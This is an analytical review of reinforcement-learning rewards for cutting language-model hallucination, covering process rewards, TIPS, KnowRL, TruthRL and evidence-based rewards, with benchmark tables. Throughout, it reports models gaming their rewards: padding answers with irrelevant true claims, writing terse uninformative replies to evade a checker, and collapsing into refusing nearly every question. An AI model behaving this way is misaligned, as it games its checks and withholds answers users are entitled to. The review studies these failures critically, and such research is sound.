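DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the development of R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes the reasons given in DeepSeek's report:

- It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it adds work.

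The objection about reward hacking also applies to preference rewards. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), any reward from a model instead of fixed rules becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. The developers used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. This favors checking answers where possible, but it doesn't show that RLHF is safer than a process reward.

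Some of these problems are now easier to handle, at least for particular tasks. Methods that check text against a source can treat each sentence or claim as a step, though this wouldn't suit every kind of reasoning. Judging the steps can also require less labeling. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find wrong steps without step labels.

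Fan and colleagues' method, Thinking-Induced Process Supervision (TIPS), gives the model a problem and a solution. The model reasons through the solution, labels each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final answer is right. It receives a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 if it isn't, regardless of how it labeled the steps. Fan and colleagues expect the step labels to improve anyway, because a model that identifies where a solution goes wrong will more often predict the outcome correctly.

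They also prove a lower limit on how much the model's thinking must reveal about which steps are valid:

information about steps ≥ initial uncertainty − prediction error − remaining uncertainty.

The initial uncertainty is the uncertainty in the model's prediction of the outcome before it starts thinking. The remaining uncertainty is what would be left if the prediction could also use the validity of each step. Suppose half the solutions are right and the model can't predict which in advance, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If its predictions are wrong 11% of the time, the error term is 0.5 bits. In mathematics, the validity of the steps nearly determines the outcome, so the remaining uncertainty might be only 0.1 bits. The thinking must then contain at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4 bits of information about the steps. If the remaining uncertainty were 0.6 bits instead, the limit would be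 negative and would not rule out thinking that contains no information about the steps.

That second case is closer to factual hallucination. Knowing that the Atlas sentence is false barely helps predict whether the final answer is right, so a model can make that prediction almost as well without checking the sentence. Jia and colleagues' theorem about outcome supervision has the same limitation.

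TIPS worked very well in mathematics. On ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there isn't one, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 after training on 3,200 solutions. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on OpenAI's human step labels scored 56.5, and GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 without special training. An instruction-tuned version of the Qwen3 model started at 63.8 and reached 77.7 with TIPS, compared with 62.8 after ordinary training in solving problems.

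Two experts also checked the instruction-tuned version's assessments of 60 solutions. It correctly located the first error in 47 but gave an accurate explanation in only 38.

The gains were smaller on tasks where a model uses tools over several turns. Three models found the first error more often, by an average of 2.5 to 5.4 points, but still in fewer than half of cases. On multi-hop questions from HotpotQA, the part of the test closest to factual hallucination, two models improved by 0.8 points and the third got worse by 3.2.

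TIPS can also fail in mathematics. As Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got better at predicting outcomes, its ability to find wrong steps improved and then declined. Fan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to detect wrong solutions without locating the error.

Getting better at finding errors improved the verifier's choice of answers only slightly. When the 4-billion-parameter model picked the best of eight solutions, its choices were right 73.3% of the time after TIPS training and 72.8% before. Fan and colleagues did not use the verifier's scores to train another model or measure hallucination. Their results answer DeepSeek's complaint that steps are hard to judge, at least in mathematics, but don't show whether the verifier would stay reliable while a model was learning to exploit it.

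### What the checking costs

Checking every step takes computing time, but it can reduce the total if it shortens the responses. FaithRL took 40% more GPU hours than GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but 11% fewer on Qwen3-0.6B and 18% fewer on Qwen3-1.7B. Verification and the search for similar sentences took up about 30% of FaithRL's total time. The savings came from shorter responses, which for Qwen3-1.7B averaged 231 tokens during training, compared with 1,805 under GRPO. If GRPO's responses were already short, checking each step would probably only add computing time.

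SSC-GRPO took 43% to 46% longer per training step than GRPO, mostly because it checks each reasoning step against the other rollouts. Hu and colleagues gave both methods the same training data but not the same computing time. GRPO might have closed some of the 1.4-point gap if it had used the extra time to train on more questions or sample more responses to each one.

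## How much of the gain comes from saying "I don't know"

KnowRL (Ren et al.) combines a process reward with a reward for declining to answer. It lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA by 20 percentage points, but the model's refusal rate rose by 20 points and it got no more questions right. The reward for refusals seems to have produced most of this change, and methods that reward refusals without checking any reasoning achieve similar reductions in wrong answers.

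### How KnowRL scores a response

KnowRL trains on factual questions matched with Wikipedia text. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then splits the chain of thought into atomic facts, much as FActScore does, and checks each against the Wikipedia text. The response earns the sum of three rewards:

- **Format:** +1 if the reasoning and the answer are correctly marked off, −1 if not.
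- **Answer:** +2 if correct, +1 for an explicit refusal, −1 if wrong.
- **Facts:** the share of atomic facts that the text supports, from 0 to 1. A chain of thought with no facts scores 0.

For a correctly formatted response, a wrong answer therefore scores between 0 and 1 in total, a refusal between 2 and 3, and a right answer between 3 and 4, so a wrong answer scores less than a refusal even if its reasoning is flawless.

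GRPO turns this sum into one advantage for the whole response, so KnowRL judges facts separately but doesn't direct the credit to them.

### Five right answers before and after

The headline reduction of 20.3 points (26%) comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose incorrect rate on SimpleQA fell from 78.00% to 57.67%. These are the counts for the 300 questions in the test:

| | Before | After |
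|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong | 234 | 173 |
| Refused | 61 | 122 |

Ren and colleagues interpret the extra refusals as a sign that the model has learned to recognize what it doesn't know, but five right answers are too few to show that. If the model had refused 61 of its 239 answered questions at random, it would still have had about a 23% chance of keeping all five right answers.

A 14-billion-parameter version gives a little more support. Its right answers rose from 11 to 16 while its refusals rose from 40 to 79. But on Chinese SimpleQA, a similar test, its right answers fell from 91 to 83.

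### Which reward did the work

Ren and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model with different combinations of the rewards. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Rewards | SimpleQA: wrong | Refused | Chinese SimpleQA: wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 74.0 | 24.0 | 74.3 | 20.0 |
| Format and facts | 80.7 | 17.3 | 75.3 | 17.3 |
| Format and answer | 60.7 | 37.3 | 41.0 | 55.0 |
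| All three (KnowRL) | 57.7 | 40.7 | 58.3 | 35.0 |
| All three, but −1 for refusals | 78.7 | 20.3 | 84.3 | 8.7 |

Adding only the fact reward made wrong answers more common, perhaps because the model can earn that reward by attempting an answer but not by refusing without stating any facts.

The answer reward accounts for most of the improvement on SimpleQA. Adding it to the format reward lowered the incorrect rate by 13.3 points, and adding the fact reward as well brought the drop to 16.3. The extra 3 points amount to nine questions, which could easily be chance. On Chinese SimpleQA, the version without the fact reward had a lower incorrect rate than full KnowRL (41.0% against 58.3%), but it also answered fewer questions correctly (4.0% against 6.7%).

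The last row, which is the most informative, keeps the fact reward and changes only the value of a refusal, from +1 to −1. This change alone returned the SimpleQA incorrect rate to 78.7%, slightly above its level before training.

The fact reward may help in other ways. With only the format and fact rewards, the model scored 47.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 40.9% before training and 36.9% with full KnowRL.

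### When answering pays

The payments determine how confident a model should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns R, an abstention earns A and a wrong answer costs W. A model that has a probability c of being right expects cR − (1 − c)W from answering, so answering pays when

c > (A + W) / (R + W).

| Reward | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
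| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL, answer reward | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| KnowRL, refusals penalized | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0% |

The first row shows the zero-one grading that favors guessing. *TIAR* (2026) derives the 50% threshold for TruthRL, an outcome-based method, and criticizes it for staying the same regardless of question difficulty. Two other papers make the threshold adjustable: *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining, and *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) varies the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer scores 1 and an abstention scores 0, a penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 100 gives 99%.

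KnowRL's fact reward can lower the threshold for answering from 67% to 33%, because an answer earns an extra point if the reasoning behind it is fully supported and a refusal would contain no facts. This could explain why adding the fact reward reduced refusals on Chinese SimpleQA. However, refusals rose slightly on SimpleQA.

Under GRPO, these thresholds emerge from comparing the rollouts in each group, without the model calculating them. Suppose that under TruthRL's reward, two of eight rollouts are right, four are wrong and two are abstentions. The average reward is −0.25, so an abstention, which scores 0, has a positive advantage and training encourages it. If four were right and two wrong, the average would be +0.25 and training would discourage abstaining.

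A model that gets most of its training questions wrong may learn to abstain on everything, and it then has nothing to learn from because every response earns the same reward. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 can cause this collapse early in training. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained with KnowRL also ended up refusing in every run that used the learning rate in KnowRL's released code or skipped the initial training on written examples.

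### The same effect without checking the reasoning

The method in *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores only the final answer, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The researchers, a different team from the one that built SimpleQA, trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. Unusually, their baselines included RLHF. The table shows average percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answering without any source text.

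| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| RLHF | 20.7 | 57.8 | 21.5 |
| 1 for a right answer, −1 for anything else | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

TruthRL's incorrect rate was 65% lower than RLHF's, although both use outcome rewards. With retrieved documents, the rates were 18.8% for TruthRL and 49.6% for RLHF. So a large reduction relative to RLHF doesn't require a process reward. TruthRL achieves it by scoring abstentions and wrong answers differently.

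Wei and colleagues then varied the reward for abstaining. By the formula above, rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. These results are for CRAG with retrieved documents.

| Payment for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward for "I don't know" from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1. Raising it again cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1. The second increase is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

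They also tried adding a reward for the quality of the reasoning, in three ways. The incorrect rate on CRAG stayed between 19.1% and 19.4%, compared with 19.4% without that reward. Adding it to the outcome reward raised the reasoning score from 56.6 to 59.1, while the other two methods lowered the score. One of those multiplied the outcome reward by 1 plus the reasoning score. The outcome reward for a wrong answer is −1, so this formula penalizes a wrong answer more when the reasoning is good. These designs were simple, and a better one might do more, but the results give no sign that rewarding good reasoning reduces wrong answers once the model has a reason to abstain.

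### KnowRL against TruthRL

Ren and colleagues compared the two methods by training the same models with each, changing only the reward. They evaluated each model twice, once with a single response per question and once by averaging over five responses sampled with some randomness. The table shows the incorrect rate on SimpleQA, with the refusal rate in brackets.

| Model | Evaluation | Untrained | TruthRL | KnowRL |
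|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Single | 78.00 (20.33) | 61.00 (37.67) | 57.67 (40.67) |
| | Five-response average | 62.47 (34.33) | 50.73 (46.07) | 48.27 (48.93) |
| Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview | Single | 76.33 (21.33) | 56.00 (41.67) | 60.33 (37.67) |
| | Five-response average | 59.47 (35.73) | 49.07 (46.60) | 40.20 (56.60) |

With single responses, KnowRL and TruthRL each have the lower incorrect rate on one model. Averaged over five responses, KnowRL has the lower rate on both models, but it also refuses more often on both, as expected from its higher threshold. Its lower incorrect rate therefore comes from refusing more, since TruthRL was right slightly more often on the questions the models answered (5.9% against 5.5% for the DeepSeek model and 8.2% against 7.3% for Skywork).

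How responses are sampled also has a large effect on the incorrect rate. Between the two evaluations, the rate fell by 15.5 points for the DeepSeek model and 16.9 for Skywork without any training, almost as much as KnowRL's headline reduction.

Independent tests of KnowRL suggest that its effect depends on how often a model already abstains. Amatya and colleagues tested KnowRL's released model and found that it declined most SimpleQA questions. Its score rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but that score excludes the questions it declined. They also applied KnowRL's training to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already declined 81.2% of the SimpleQA questions they used. Afterward it declined 82.2%, and its accuracy on the rest went from 18.1% to 18.0%. They trained each method only once, using small add-on weights (adapters) instead of changing the whole model, so this one negative result doesn't prove that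 KnowRL can't help such models.

### Checking a whole response against evidence

An outcome reward can also depend on factual accuracy. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use what they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward. They retrieve web pages about each question and use a language model to check whether anything in the response contradicts those pages. The response earns 1 if nothing does and 0 otherwise, so one false claim lowers the reward as much as twenty.

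For short questions, "I don't know" gets a reward of 1, the same as a right answer. By the formula above, answering does as well as abstaining only if the model is certain to be right, so the reward alone gives it no incentive to keep answering. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps it from always abstaining. Wrong answers become unlikely, while right answers and abstentions stay in roughly their original proportions. In an invented example, a model that starts out 60% right, 35% wrong and 5% abstaining on a question ends up 92% right and 8% abstaining. If it starts out 1% right, 89% wrong and 10% abstaining, it ends up abstaining 91% of the time.

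In experiments on Qwen3-8B, Chen and colleagues compared this reward with VeriScore, which splits a response into claims and rewards the share that retrieved evidence supports. Both methods give one score per response, so they differ in how they judge a response but not in where they assign credit. A third version used a language model's rating of overall quality, which is fairly close to a preference reward.

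| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| Claim by claim (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Whole response | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The whole-response reward did best on both measures of hallucination and preserved general quality, which the claim-level reward damaged. In biographies, the model trained with the whole-response reward left out claims it was likely to get wrong, so the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

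The whole-response reward beat the claim-level reward by 3 points on long answers and 15 on short ones. The larger gap on short answers may come partly from the reward for abstaining, since "I don't know" contains no claims for VeriScore to support. The model can also exploit the whole-response reward. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak, it wrote very short, uninformative responses, which give the checker little to contradict.

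A later comparison found almost no difference on long answers. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained four models with each reward and tested them on five sets of long-answer questions. Their score combines the share and the number of supported claims, so a model can't do well by writing very little.

| Model | Untrained | Claim by claim | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
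| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The different scoring doesn't fully explain the disagreement. If the whole-response reward had removed false claims and kept the correct ones, as in the original study, this score should have risen too. For biographies by Qwen3-8B, it rose only from 39.9 to 40.1. The training questions also differed, and Luo and colleagues tested these rewards as baselines for their own method. Their results don't favor either way of judging a response.

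Claim-level rewards can also be exploited. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) proposes one that also increases with the number of supported claims, to discourage short answers. Amatya and colleagues found that this reward rises when a model adds true but irrelevant claims. Such claims appeared in 36% of the biographies from the model they trained with it. This doesn't show that the reward caused the padding, because the other methods that produced long answers had rates at least as high.

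The same model also gave many more wrong answers when it abstained less. After training, it declined 41% of SimpleQA questions, down from 81%. Its correct rate rose slightly, from 3.4% to 5.2%, but its incorrect rate rose from 15% to 53%. Amatya and colleagues ran only a tenth of the published training, so the full method might behave differently.

### When abstaining is an improvement

An abstention is most useful when it replaces an answer that would have been wrong. One can estimate how well a model chooses when to abstain by comparing its results before and after training. If right answers fall by 2 points while abstentions rise by 20, about 10% of the new abstentions replaced right answers. If the model abstained at random, that share would be about equal to its original accuracy on the questions it answered.

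| Method and test | Right | Abstained | New abstentions that replaced right answers | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowRL, Skywork, SimpleQA | 4.8 → 3.2 | 35.7 → 56.6 | 8% | 7% |
| KnowRL, DeepSeek 7B, SimpleQA | 3.2 → 2.8 | 34.3 → 48.9 | 3% | 5% |
| TruthRL, Llama, four tests without source text | 32.1 → 31.0 | 14.8 → 48.5 | 3% | 38% |
| Whole-response reward, Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 20.4 → 18.0 | 8.4 → 55.2 | 5% | 22% |
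| Whole-response reward, Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 48.8 → 44.2 | 1.2 → 27.5 | 18% | 49% |

The KnowRL rows use the five-response averages. On Skywork, KnowRL's new refusals replaced right answers at least as often as random refusals would. Refusals under TruthRL and the whole-response reward did so much less often. These are net figures, so any new right answers a model learned in training would hide some of the losses. A stricter test compares TruthRL with the version that never abstained, which was right 36.7% of the time. In that comparison, about 12% of TruthRL's abstentions replaced right answers, far below the 37% expected at random.

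SimpleQA is a poor test of whether a model knows when to say "I don't know" if the model gets almost everything wrong. Skywork's refusals reduced its right answers by 1.6 points and its wrong answers by 19.3 points, which is a good trade for most users even if the model chose which questions to refuse at random. But a model that refused every question would have an incorrect rate of zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't establish how often KnowRL refuses questions the model could have answered.

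Two further checks help distinguish selective abstention from a general habit of refusing. The first is to forbid abstention and see whether the model still has the knowledge. When Chen and colleagues did this, Qwen3-8B answered 20.2% of PopQA's factual questions correctly before training and 20.6% afterward. The second is to ask questions that the model can usually answer. On school mathematics problems, Wei and colleagues found that TruthRL abstained on only 2.7% and got 84.6% right, while a model trained by imitation to say "I don't know" abstained on 91.3% and got 2.4% right.

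TruthRL can fail in the same way if its verifier is poor. When a simple rule replaced the language model that normally judges answers during training, the trained model answered 3.6% of CRAG questions wrongly and essentially none correctly. It abstained on the rest, so its low hallucination rate would be misleading if reported alone.

For long answers, refusing outright usually withholds too much, because a model that gets someone's date of birth wrong may still get their profession right. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, methods based on abstention lowered the combined score of Qwen3-8B from 65.6 to 30.2. Their own method withholds only parts of an answer. They labeled each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable by checking its claims against search results, and had GPT-5 rewrite the final answer without the unreliable material. They then trained the model to imitate both the labels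 and the rewritten answers.

This training raised the score to 69.1 for Qwen3-8B and from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, more than either reinforcement learning reward did. It is process-based because it judges steps, but it uses examples instead of rewards. The step labels also seem to matter, since Llama scored 55.7 instead of 61.1 on biographies when it learned from the rewritten answers without the labels.
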